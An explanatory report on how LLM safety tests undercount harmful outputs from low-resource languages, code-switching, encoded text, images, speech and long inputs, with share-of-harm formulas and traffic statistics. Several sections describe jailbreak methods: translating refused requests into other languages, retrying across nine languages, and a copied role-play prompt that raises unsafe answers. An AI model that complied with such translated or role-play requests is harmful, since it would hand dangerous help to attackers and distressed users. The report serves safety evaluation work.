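# Low-resource languages and unusual input formats in estimates of harmful AI outputs

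## What are low-resource languages and unusual input formats, and what does a safety test measure?

Large language models are AI systems that read text, and often images and sound, and write a reply. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a bomb, and run safety tests to measure how often the models comply anyway. Most of these tests consist of short questions in English and a few other widely used languages. But users also write in Swahili, in Hindi spelled with Latin letters, or in Spanish that switches to English mid-sentence, and they send photographs, voice messages and whole contracts. A model can refuse a request in English and comply with the same request in another form, so a test in English may miss some of the harm. How much it misses depends on how common the other inputs are, what people ask in them, and how much worse the answers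 get.

### The parts of a safety test

In a safety test, a model answers a set of prompts, a grader decides which answers are harmful, and the testers compute a rate from those decisions. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe an early test in several languages in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. (A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.) They took 315 harmful requests in English, most of them from records of people trying to provoke bad answers from a model, and had native speakers translate each one into nine languages. Two OpenAI models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, answered all 3,150 prompts. Google Translate translated the answers into English, and GPT-4 graded them as safe, unsafe or invalid, meaning that they missed the point or made no sense. The published figure was the percentage of all answers that were unsafe.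 For GPT-4, it was 0.95% in English and averaged 10.16% across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. These rates are for 2023 models and do not describe current systems.

Choices at every step of a safety test affect the result. Invalid answers stay in the denominator, so a model that writes gibberish in Javanese can score better than one that writes good Javanese and sometimes complies with harmful requests. The choice of grader also matters. On a smaller trial set, Deng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of human graders and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But the humans also read machine translations, so the comparison could not detect translation errors. Developers now routinely use model graders. OpenAI, for example, uses them to compute "not_unsafe", the share of answers that do not break its policies. In the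 tests reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), people checked the model grader's verdicts, and the human verdict counted when the two disagreed.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests but be useless, so many tests also include harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) ran 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of the European Union's 24 official languages and used a small OpenAI model to sort the answers into accepted, rejected and unclear. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also publishes results for both kinds of prompt and calls the share of harmless prompts refused the over-refusal rate.

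The samples are often small. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, with requests from the public collection HarmBench. In English the model gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts. Across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts, or 9.3%. The gap between English and the rest is probably real, but its exact size is less certain, since a model with a true failure rate of 4% would still answer all 75 English prompts safely about one time in twenty. The ranking of the other five languages means very little, because the worst had 8 unsafe answers and the best had 5.

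### How models learn to refuse

A model first learns to predict text from a huge amount of writing, mostly from the web, and picks up many languages along the way. At this stage it has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers then train it further on example conversations and ratings of its answers, rewarding it for declining harmful requests and helping with the rest. OpenAI describes these trained refusals as one layer of protection, supplemented by separate classifiers, which are programs that flag dangerous content. Deng and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch between the two training stages, because the model learns many languages in the first but the second has dealt mainly with English.

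The evidence that safety training is mostly in English is indirect, because it comes from published research and developers' reports rather than the training data. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from the main language technology conferences between 2020 and 2024. English-only safety papers outnumbered the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as much research as English. They also reviewed developers' reports on 24 leading models. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five reports mentioned safety training and adversarial testing in more than one. Some developers may have done such work without reporting it. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) still describes the field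 as focused on English, but it cites the same survey, so it is not independent evidence.

Safety data in other languages can be thin even where it exists. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 datasets for content in Hausa, Swahili and French. They warn that a collection advertised as having 14 languages and 20,000 examples may hold only a few hundred machine-translated prompts for one of the smaller languages, checked by a single person. They found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili.

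### Which languages are low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text for a model to learn from. Researchers usually measure this by the language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train models on. Deng and colleagues call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Kanepajs and colleagues use the same cut-offs.

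The number of speakers is a poor guide to the result. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of language proficiency, lists each language's speakers (native and second-language) beside its share of the pages in a 2026 crawl. The last column below applies the cut-offs to the benchmark's figures.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Resource level |
|---|---|---|---|
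| German | 135 | 5.98% | high |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% | high |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | medium |
| Finnish | 5.5 | 0.37% | medium |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | low |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049% | low |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | low |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | low |

Tamil has more than a hundred times as many speakers as Basque but the same share of the web. Tagalog has eight times as many speakers as Czech but about a hundredth of the pages, which Burkert and colleagues attribute to the Philippine internet being largely in English. Many people speak low-resource languages. *MuBench* (2025), another multilingual benchmark, lists 17 languages that fall below 0.1%, and its counts of their native speakers total about 720 million. Kanepajs and colleagues estimate that all low-resource languages together have 1.2 billion speakers and make up more than 90% of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

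The cut-offs are a convention, and languages near a boundary can end up on either side, partly because people measure different things. *MuBench* counts tokens, the word fragments that models process, and puts Bengali at 0.18%, which makes it medium-resource, while Deng and colleagues treat it as low-resource. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) gives Persian 0.7% of Common Crawl's pages but 0.9% of websites in a separate survey. The counts also depend on software that identifies each page's language, and Burkert and colleagues suspect that it undercounts several languages with non-Latin scripts. Common Crawl (2024) also acknowledges that its data has always favoured English.

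Web text is also only one kind of resource. Korean and Arabic each make up less than 1% of it, but Burkert and colleagues place both in their top tier because the leading developers invest specifically in them. Swahili is low-resource by its share of the web, but Onuoha and colleagues class it as mid-level because it has more curated datasets than Hausa. Curated data may well matter more for safety, since a model can learn to read a language from web pages without being trained on any refusals in it.

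### Other unusual inputs

A message can also be unusual in how the user writes or sends it. Code-switching means using two or more languages within one message or conversation, as in "Necesito una receta para mañana, something quick with chicken". Millions of bilingual people talk like this. Romanised text uses Latin letters for a language normally written in another script. For example, a Hindi speaker with an English keyboard might type "aaj mausam kaisa hai" to ask what the weather is like today. Encoded text has been changed by a rule that disguises the letters or replaces them with other symbols. Websites for geocachers, who hunt for hidden containers with GPS, encode hints by moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "under the bridge" becomes "haqre gur oevqtr". A geocacher might paste the hint into a chatbot instead of decoding it by hand.

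Other input formats include images, speech and long context. With image input, the user sends a picture, alone or with text, such as a photo of a washing machine's control panel and a question about which setting is for wool. The picture may also contain writing. Speech input is a spoken message, as when a cook with wet hands asks how long to boil an egg. Long context means that the model must process a lot of text at once, as when a tenant uploads a sixty-page lease and asks about the notice period. Any of these can be combined with a low-resource language. For example, a voice message in Swahili with some English words is not unusual in Nairobi.

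### Ordinary speakers and deliberate attackers

Two people can send a model the same Swahili sentence for different reasons. One speaks Swahili and is using her own language. The other has used a translation service to try to get an answer that the model refuses to give in English. Deng and colleagues call the first case unintentional and the second intentional.

Speakers of low-resource languages can be harmed even when they aren't trying to get around a safeguard. Deng and colleagues give an example in which ChatGPT was asked how to hide self-harm from other people. Its safeguards worked in English and Chinese, but it tended to produce unsafe content in Thai and Swahili. A person who asks this question in Swahili is more likely to be in distress than to be testing the software.

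An attacker whose request fails in one language can try another. Deng and colleagues modelled this by counting a request as a success if it drew an unsafe answer in any of nine languages. GPT-4 failed on 27.3% of requests by that count, compared with an average of about 6% when each language was counted separately. The lower figure is closer to what a speaker of one language faces, though the rates differed considerably between languages. Attackers can also use methods that need no translation. A role-play instruction copied from a jailbreak website raised GPT-4's unsafe rate in English from 0.95% to 28.25%. A weakness in one language may therefore matter much more to the people who speak it than to an attacker who already has another way in.

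### Failure rate and harmful-output rate

Nearly all the percentages so far are failure rates, meaning the fraction of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. The harmful-output rate is the fraction of all messages that receive a harmful answer. It can be thousands of times lower than the failure rate because most messages in real use are not harmful requests.

Suppose that a model receives a million messages in Swahili in a month, that 1,000 of them are harmful requests, and that it gives a harmful answer to 100 of those. The failure rate is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The harmful-output rate is 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%. If we leave aside harmful answers to innocent questions, such as a dangerously wrong dose of a medicine, the two are linked by a simple product:

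harmful-output rate = fraction of messages that are harmful requests × failure rate

If users sent ten times as many harmful requests, the harmful-output rate would rise to 0.1%, but benchmark results would not change, because the model would be no more likely to fail on any given harmful request.

This matters for how one reads the best-known result of Deng and colleagues. They write that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to come across harmful content by accident. What they measured is that the models failed about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones when they received the same harmful requests. The statement about speakers follows only if people make such requests equally often in both groups of languages, and the test has nothing to say about that. (A group's share of all harm depends on its traffic share as well.)

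Developers give a similar warning about their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, presents results on difficult conversations drawn from real use. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A hard set like this is useful for comparing one model with the next because almost every model now scores near the top on easy prompts.

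Estimating how often a model produces harmful outputs requires ordinary conversations, including harmless ones. OpenAI has tried this with WildChat, a public collection of chats from users who received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing them. OpenAI takes a representative sample rather than selecting difficult prompts, has a new model write the final reply in each conversation, and checks how well the results represent that model's recent traffic. However, a sample that mirrors traffic contains very few messages in any rare language or format.

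## How can a small share of traffic produce a large share of harmful outputs?

A rare input group can account for a large share of harmful outputs if its messages lead to them often enough. How large depends on the group's fraction of all messages (its traffic share) and its harmful-output rate divided by that of the rest of traffic (its risk ratio). Epidemiologists use the same formulas to estimate how many cases of a disease come from a small number of people at high risk.

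### The share-of-harm formula

Let w be the group's traffic share, k its risk ratio and h the harmful-output rate in the rest of traffic. The group's own rate is then kh. Out of N messages, wN belong to the group and lead to wN × kh harmful outputs, while the other (1 − w)N lead to (1 − w)N × h. If we divide the group's harmful outputs by the total, N and h cancel:

share of harm = wk / (1 − w + wk)

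Ko, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors*, use the same expression for the proportion of anaemia cases that occur among people with a given risk factor. A group causes exactly half of all harm when its harmful outputs equal those of everything else, so that wk = 1 − w. This happens at

break-even risk ratio = (1 − w) / w

The table gives the share of harm for several traffic shares and risk ratios.

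| Traffic share | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 100 | Break-even k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.1% | 999 |
| 1% | 2.9% | 9.2% | 16.8% | 50.3% | 99 |
| 2% | 5.8% | 16.9% | 29.0% | 67.1% | 49 |
| 5% | 13.6% | 34.5% | 51.3% | 84.0% | 19 |
| 10% | 25.0% | 52.6% | 69.0% | 91.7% | 9 |

When wk is small, a group with a share w of traffic and k times the usual risk causes roughly wk of the harm. A group with 1% of traffic and three times the usual risk therefore causes about 3% of the harm. Its risk would have to be tens of times the usual level to change the total much.

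Below the break-even ratio, most harm comes from ordinary inputs. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* recounts the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's similar observation that many people at small risk of a disease may produce more cases than a few people at high risk. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues found the same pattern in a population followed for 29 years, where most dementia cases arose among people at normal risk.

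The answer also depends on how one groups the traffic. Suppose that ten languages each have 0.2% of traffic and are each twenty times as risky as the common inputs. Each language accounts for only about 3% of the harm and looks negligible alone, but together they have 2% of traffic and account for 29% of the harm. One can add shares this way only if every message belongs to exactly one group. If a photo with a Swahili caption counts towards both images and Swahili, the shares may sum to more than 100%. Ko and colleagues give the same warning about the overlapping causes of anaemia.

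### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model receives 10 million messages. Of these, 2% (200,000) belong to an unusual group with a harmful-output rate of 1%, and the other 9.8 million have a rate of 0.05%. The unusual group produces 2,000 harmful outputs and the other messages produce 4,900, for a total of 6,900, or 0.069% of all messages. The unusual group's rate is 20 times that of the other messages (a risk ratio of 20), so the group produces 29% of the harmful outputs with 2% of the traffic.

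If the developer tests only common inputs, it will measure a rate of 0.05%, apply it to all 10 million messages and forecast 5,000 harmful outputs, which is 1,900 too low. The shortfall is slightly less than the 2,000 harmful outputs from the unusual group because the developer has assumed that unusual messages are as safe as the rest, so the forecast still includes 100 harmful outputs from that group.

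Epidemiologists would get the same gap from a formula that Levin introduced in 1953, which *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys* explains. It gives the proportion of cases that would disappear if the people exposed to a risk factor had the same risk as everyone else:

avoidable share = w(k − 1) / (1 + w(k − 1))

With a traffic share of 2% and a risk ratio of 20, this is 0.38 / 1.38, or 27.5%, which matches 1,900 out of 6,900. So a developer that never tests a group underestimates total harm by the same fraction it could remove by making that group as safe as the rest.

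The example's overall rate, 0.069%, is close to a measured one, although its rates for the two groups are invented. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire replayed 150,454 production inputs through a chat system with content filters. An automatic grader judged about 0.08% of the answers shown to users harmful. At the example's rate, a billion messages would produce 690,000 harmful outputs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may give only safe answers in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

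### Tests with the wrong mix

A test can also contain too many prompts from the unusual group. Suppose the developer takes half its prompts from each group and reports the plain average. The result is (1% + 0.05%) / 2 = 0.525%, more than seven times the true rate of 0.069%, and the forecast is 52,500 harmful outputs instead of 6,900. Using equal numbers of prompts is sensible for comparing the two groups, but the plain average of their rates should not be used as the rate in deployment.

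Both errors follow from one formula. For each group i, let t be its test share, w its traffic share and h its harmful-output rate. The test average is the sum of t × h over all groups and the true rate is the sum of w × h, so

error = Σ (tᵢ − wᵢ) × hᵢ

For the test with equal halves, this gives an overestimate of 0.48 × 1% − 0.48 × 0.05%, or 0.456 percentage points. For the test without the unusual group, it gives −0.02 × 1% + 0.02 × 0.05%, or −0.019 percentage points, an underestimate that accounts for the missing 1,900 harmful outputs.

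With two groups of prompts, the error in the estimated rate of harmful outputs is the difference between a group's share of the test and its share of real traffic, multiplied by the difference between the two groups' rates, so a wrong mix causes no error if both groups have the same rate. With more groups, errors can cancel. A test with too many Bengali prompts and no images might come close to the right total by luck, and correcting only the Bengali share would then make the forecast worse.

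The formula works for any way of dividing traffic, including into harmful and harmless requests. Safety tests usually differ most from real use in their mix of these two. Hu and colleagues also tested the same filters on 1,250 English prompts that annotators had written to cover sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. Between 2.0% and 2.7% of the answers shown were harmful, depending on where the filters were placed, which is roughly 25 to 33 times the production rate. Hu and colleagues warn against projecting these figures onto real traffic.

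The mix of prompts distorted comparisons between filter setups as well as the harmful fraction itself. When Hu and colleagues removed the filter on users' messages and kept only the one on answers, the harmful fraction rose by about a third on the written prompts (from 2.00% to 2.65%) but by 1.7% in production (from 0.0785% to 0.0798%). Some of the gap between the written and production fractions may come from grading, because people graded the written set, while privacy rules prevented staff from reading production messages.

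Even with the right mix of traffic, an estimate can be wrong if the measured rates of harmful answers are wrong. Testers often take only one or a few answers per prompt, but *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some prompts a harmful answer appears only after 10,000 or more attempts. A test can also differ from the product in ways unrelated to the prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed ChatGPT conversations with new OpenAI models and compared the resulting forecasts with the rates of bad behaviour after release. For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, and less from changes in what users sent.

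That comparison used recent traffic from the same product, so the mix had little time to change. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic.

### Groups that nobody tested

A developer can correct a wrong mix by reweighting the results, using each group's share of traffic instead of its share of the test. For the test with equal halves, this gives 0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 0.05% = 0.069%, the true rate. A lopsided test is therefore not a serious problem as long as the developer knows the traffic shares and has measured every group.

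Reweighting cannot help with a group that has no prompts in the test, because there is no measured rate to multiply by the traffic share. The developer can drop the group, which brings back the forecast of 5,000, or guess its rate. In the example, even if the developer knew the rate for common inputs exactly, the rate in the unusual group could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the total could be anywhere from 4,900 to 204,900 harmful outputs. The developer would need a reason from outside the test to rule out even the upper figure, which nobody would expect.

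Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that even a test with no harmful answers puts no upper limit on harm in deployment unless one assumes some link between the test inputs and the deployment inputs. The harm could come almost entirely from inputs that the test rarely samples, and adding more English prompts does not change this. A developer might assume that a model treats an untested language like a related, tested one. This may be a reasonable guess, but only results from the untested language can check it.

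Even a small test greatly narrows the range. Kaur calculates that if 520 independent prompts produce no harmful output, the rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. If the developer had drawn 520 messages at random from the unusual group and found no harmful outputs, its upper estimate for that group would have fallen from 200,000 harmful outputs to a little over 1,100.

Groups of conversations can go untested for practical reasons. Williams and colleagues left out conversations with file attachments because their software could not yet process them. They also excluded business customers and programs that use the models through OpenAI's API. They say their estimates best represent the remaining traffic. The error factors above are also for that traffic, so they don't measure how a model answers a question about an uploaded lease.

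### How often people ask and how often the model fails

Multiplying the frequency of harmful requests by the failure rate leaves out harmful answers to innocent requests. With those added, a group's rate is

harmful-output rate = q × f + b

Here q is the fraction of messages that are harmful requests, f is the failure rate, and b is the fraction of all messages that are innocent requests but receive a harmful answer.

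If b is zero and 5% of messages in both groups are harmful requests, the example's rates correspond to a failure rate of 20% in the unusual group and 1% in the common inputs. If users in the unusual group made harmful requests half as often, the group would produce 1,000 harmful outputs instead of 2,000, and its share of all harmful outputs would fall from 29% to 17%. If they made them twice as often, its share would rise to 45%.

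When b is zero, the risk ratio is the product of two other ratios:

k = (q in the group / q in the rest) × (f in the group / f in the rest)

Most safety benchmarks measure only the ratio of failure rates between unusual and ordinary inputs, and the failure rate is not always higher for unusual inputs. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B complied with 13.0% of harmful requests in English but 5.3% after translation.

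People can also send more harmful requests in unusual formats because the model is weaker there. In the example, users send 490,000 harmful requests as common inputs. Suppose 1% of these, or 4,900, come from people who learn that an unusual format works better and switch to it. They now get 980 harmful answers instead of 49. The total number of harmful answers rises to about 7,800 and the unusual group's share of them to 38%, although its share of traffic rises only from 2.00% to 2.05%.

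A model that misreads an innocent question about a medicine can give a dangerous answer, and this probably happens more often in languages the model understands poorly. Reducing the number of harmful requests does not reduce this kind of harm. Suppose that half of the unusual group's 2,000 harmful outputs come from innocent questions. Halving the number of harmful requests then leaves 1,500 harmful outputs, and the group still causes 23% of the harm instead of 17%. A benchmark made up only of harmful requests does not measure harm from innocent ones. To measure it, graders have to judge the request and the answer separately, as Hu and colleagues' annotators did.

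### Why the risk ratio rises when only common inputs get safer

Suppose the developer then improves the model on the common inputs it tests, so that the failure rate on those inputs falls from 1% to 0.1%, while the rate for the unusual group stays at 20%. Harmful outputs from common inputs drop from 4,900 to 490, but the unusual group still produces 2,000. The risk ratio rises from 20 to 200, and the unusual group's share of harmful outputs rises from 29% to 80%.

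Nobody in this example is worse off than before, and total harm has fallen by 64%, to 2,490. *Disease proportions attributable to environment* cautions that shares of this kind are relative, so a cause can account for a small share of disease in a population with a lot of it and a large share in a population with little. A high share of harm therefore does not show that a model has become more dangerous for the group.

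A tenfold safety improvement on common inputs changes which work is worth doing, because further work on those inputs can prevent at most another 490 harmful outputs. Leaving unusual inputs out of the tests also matters more. Before the improvement, a forecast based on common inputs was 5,000 harmful outputs when the true number was 6,900. Afterward, the forecast would be 500 when the true number is 2,490. The developer's test results would improve tenfold, while total harmful outputs would fall by a factor of less than three.

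The risk ratio k cannot rise this far if the model often fails on common inputs, because no failure rate can exceed 100%. If both groups make harmful requests equally often and b is zero, k cannot exceed 1 divided by the failure rate on common inputs. At a failure rate of 36%, the limit is 2.8, so a group with 2% of traffic could cause at most about 5% of the harm. To cause half, the group would need a risk ratio of 49, which is possible only if the model fails on about 2% or less of the harmful requests in common inputs.

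There is some evidence that safety training raises the ratio of the harmful rate in low-resource languages to the rate in high-resource ones. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 before and after its developer's safety training. The harmful rate fell from 77.4% to 35.6% in high-resource languages but only from 80.4% to 57.0% in low-resource ones, so the ratio rose from 1.04 to 1.6.

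However, Shen and colleagues excluded irrelevant answers from these rates, and the trained model gave relevant answers to 91% of the high-resource prompts but only 37% of the low-resource ones. If all answers were counted, roughly 32% would be harmful in high-resource languages and 21% in low-resource ones, so the ratio rose only among relevant answers.

A newer experiment avoids this problem because it counts harmful answers as a fraction of all harmful requests. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) started with a version of Llama-3.1-70B that no longer refused reliably because its refusal mechanism had been removed. It gave harmful answers to 67.2% of requests in six high-resource European languages and 68.7% in six with fewer resources. After they trained it to prefer refusals to harmful answers, using only English examples,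 these rates fell to 1.2% and 9.1%. The ratio of the lower-resource rate to the high-resource rate therefore rose from about 1 to nearly 8. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the same training raised the ratio only to about 1.9.

Krasnodębska and colleagues count Czech among the languages with fewer resources, although it is high-resource by the Common Crawl cut-offs, so the experiment is weak evidence about a language like Hausa. They also trained the large model on examples in all twelve languages, twelve times as many in total. Its failure rates fell to 0.17% for the stronger group and 0.77% for the weaker group. The ratio was still about 4.5, but the weaker group now failed less often than the stronger group had after training in English alone.

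## How do the inputs in safety tests differ from what users send?

To estimate total harm, a developer needs to know each input group's share of its traffic and whether its tests cover that group. Public evidence about traffic comes from OpenAI's statistics on ChatGPT users and from collections of real chats. This evidence is much better for languages than for formats. Published safety tests cover only a few languages, often not the ones people use most.

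### The languages people use with ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. The June statistics cover adults on individual plans who had sent a message in the past week. They exclude business customers and programs that use the models through the API.

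Not all non-English languages are low-resource. Spanish and Portuguese have plenty of text on the web, and Arabic is medium-resource by the Common Crawl cut-offs. In principle, nearly all of the non-English half could be writing in languages that are well represented in models' training data.

Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese, which all have far less text on the web than Spanish, have had the largest percentage increases in their share of ChatGPT users since July 2023. Their shares may still be small, but OpenAI compared only languages with at least a million active users, so at least three million people now use ChatGPT mainly in one of these three. Use has also grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia and in countries with lower levels of human development. Low-resource languages therefore probably make up a growing share of traffic, though many new users in Africa and Asia may write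 in English, French or Arabic.

The share-of-harm formula uses message counts, but OpenAI counts users. A language's share of messages can differ from its share of users because people write more as they get used to ChatGPT, sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. If 2% of users write in a certain language and all of them are new, while everyone else joined six months ago, that language accounts for only 1.3% of messages. Habits may also differ between countries, which could raise or lower a language's share of messages.

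OpenAI also assigns each user the one language in which they send the most messages. A woman in Nairobi who writes 55% of her messages in English and 45% in Swahili counts as an English user, so the Swahili total leaves out her Swahili messages. The statistics also don't identify messages that mix languages or separate Hindi in its own script from romanised Hindi, so a developer could not use them to work out how common code-switching or romanised text is.

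### What public chat logs add

Public logs contain the conversations themselves, so researchers can count messages. *WILDCHAT* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presents about a million conversations from two free chatbots that ran on OpenAI's models. Users had to agree to share their chats but needed no account. The logs run from April 2023 to May 2024, so they don't cover current use.

Zhao and colleagues used a language-detection program to label the language of each turn (a user's message and the chatbot's reply). They give the same breakdown by language for other logs, including LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a website where people could try different models, and ShareGPT, a set of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share.

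| Language | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.9% | 78.0% | 92.4% |
| Chinese | 13.4% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Russian | 11.6% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| French | 3.4% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Spanish | 2.7% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| German | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Other | 14.7% | 11.3% | 4.9% |

How researchers collect chats seems to greatly affect the mix of languages. Chinese has a share more than five times as large in WildChat as in LMSYS-Chat-1M. One likely reason is that WildChat collected chats through a free chatbot that required no registration, which would have been attractive in China and Russia, where ChatGPT is not officially available. About 16% of WildChat's users connected from Russia and 10% from China.

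A developer estimating how much harm comes from each language would get very different results depending on which of these logs it used for traffic shares. If Chinese messages were three times as risky as the rest (an invented figure), they would account for 32% of the harm with WildChat's language mix and 7% with LMSYS-Chat-1M's.

The "Other" row includes all the low-resource languages. For WildChat, it covers 62 languages with more than 100 messages each, which average about 0.24% of turns per language. These include Portuguese, Arabic and Japanese, so the typical low-resource language probably has a much smaller share. A language just above the cutoff has about 100 messages in a log of more than 2.6 million. At an overall rate of 0.08%, like the one Hu and colleagues measured in production, 100 messages would lead to 0.08 harmful answers on average. Even at twenty times that rate, there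 would be fewer than two on average. The log is evidence that people write in such a language, but it has far too few of their messages to measure how often they receive harmful answers.

For *SHARECHAT*, a newer log, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive for links to chats that users had made public. They downloaded 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dated April 2023 to October 2025. The log contains 101 languages, with English in a clear majority and Japanese second. ChatGPT supplies 72% of the conversations and Claude less than 1%, so the overall language mix mostly reflects ChatGPT use.

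Yan and colleagues argue that people may behave differently when they know in advance that researchers will read their chats, and that collecting shared links avoids this. That is a fair criticism of WildChat. But people choose which chats to share, and few would share one about self-harm or a crime. A shared chat can also be collected only if the Internet Archive has a record of its link, which may be more likely in some countries than in others.

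The most common non-English language is Spanish in OpenAI's 2026 list, Chinese in WildChat and Japanese in ShareChat. Some of this variation may reflect real change over three years, but much of it probably comes from how each organisation gathered its data. None of the three is a reliable basis for estimating each language's share of traffic in a different product.

### Images, speech and long text in traffic

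These sources don't report what share of traffic contains images or speech. OpenAI's June statistics cover languages, regions and how many kinds of task people try, but don't break messages down by format. Yan and colleagues note that earlier public logs are largely limited to plain text. For their own log, they list text, program code, source citations and some of the models' visible reasoning, but no pictures uploaded by users.

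In ShareChat, Yan and colleagues put 2.4% of requests in a category called "Multimedia". A small language model assigned each request's topic after reading the message, so this figure doesn't measure how many requests included images. A typed request for a picture of a cat could count as "Multimedia", while a question about the notice period in a photographed contract would probably fall under another topic.

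The evidence about long text is better, at least for text that users paste into the chat. The average user message in WildChat had 296 tokens, or roughly 220 English words. At most 3% of messages could have had 10,000 tokens or more (about 15 pages), because a larger share would have pushed the average above 300 even if all other messages had been empty. The average in ShareChat was 135 tokens, so the limit there is 1.4%.

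Both logs contain some very long messages. In WildChat, the standard deviation of message length is more than five times the average, which happens when most messages are short and a few are extremely long. But these limits may be too low for current traffic, because most WildChat conversations ran on models with room for only a few thousand tokens, and the counts may not include the text of uploaded files.

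Conversations also vary in length. About 59% of WildChat conversations had a single turn, and 3.7% had more than ten. ShareChat conversations averaged 4.6 turns overall, with 5.3 for ChatGPT and 1.4 for Perplexity, which people use more like a search engine. A test of single questions may therefore suit one product much better than another.

### Languages in developers' tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September, reports tests of single harmful requests in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The requests cover 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy. A matching set of harmless requests uses the same languages.

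Anthropic tested the model's general knowledge in many more languages. The model answered an average of 94.0% of questions correctly on a benchmark in 42 languages, from French and German to Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and 93.0% on another in English and ten Indian languages. But the tests of single harmful requests do not include Yoruba. Results on harmful requests would be especially useful for languages like Yoruba, because a model that answers exam questions well in a language can probably also give useful help with a harmful request in it if it does not refuse.

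The seven languages also leave out Spanish and Portuguese, two of the three most common non-English languages among ChatGPT's users, though Claude's users may speak different languages.

Anthropic reports one combined result for all seven languages. Without any special instructions, the model gave harmless answers to 94.67% of the harmful requests, a failure rate of 5.33%. If each language has the same number of prompts, the failure rate could be about 5% in every language, or 37% in one language and zero in the other six, though nothing suggests a split that extreme. Anthropic says that most of the shortfall compared with an earlier model comes from questions about illegal drugs, and it does not mention any language as the cause.

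Averages across languages have hidden large gaps. Yong and colleagues reanalysed published scores for several models from 2023 in ten languages. Vicuna, a freely available model, gave harmless answers 69.3% of the time on average but only 18.4% of the time in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM 2 (85.6% against 82.2%) but a lower score in its worst language (62.6% against 70.1%). Yong and colleagues recommend publishing the score for the worst language as well as the average. To estimate total harm, a developer would need the score for every language.

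OpenAI's main tests of GPT-6 Astra come from real conversations, so they probably include many languages, spelling mistakes and some code-switching. But the model safety chapter of the system card gives no breakdown by language. Readers cannot tell whether Swahili makes up 1% of the test or none of it, so they cannot correct the results for a different mix of languages.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, also has a section on false factual statements in multiple languages. Such statements can make answers to innocent questions dangerous.

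### Formats in developers' tests

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on forbidden requests that combine text and images. It first used this test for ChatGPT Agent, an earlier product. The test leaves out innocent questions, such as one about a photo of a pill.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has separate headings for images and long context in its chapter on capabilities, but not in its chapter on harmful requests. The harmful requests include single messages and longer conversations. For the longer conversations, experts describe a user's harmful aim and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. This lets Anthropic run many long conversations that adapt to the tested model's answers, but a model playing a user probably makes fewer typing mistakes than a real person and may switch languages only if instructed to.

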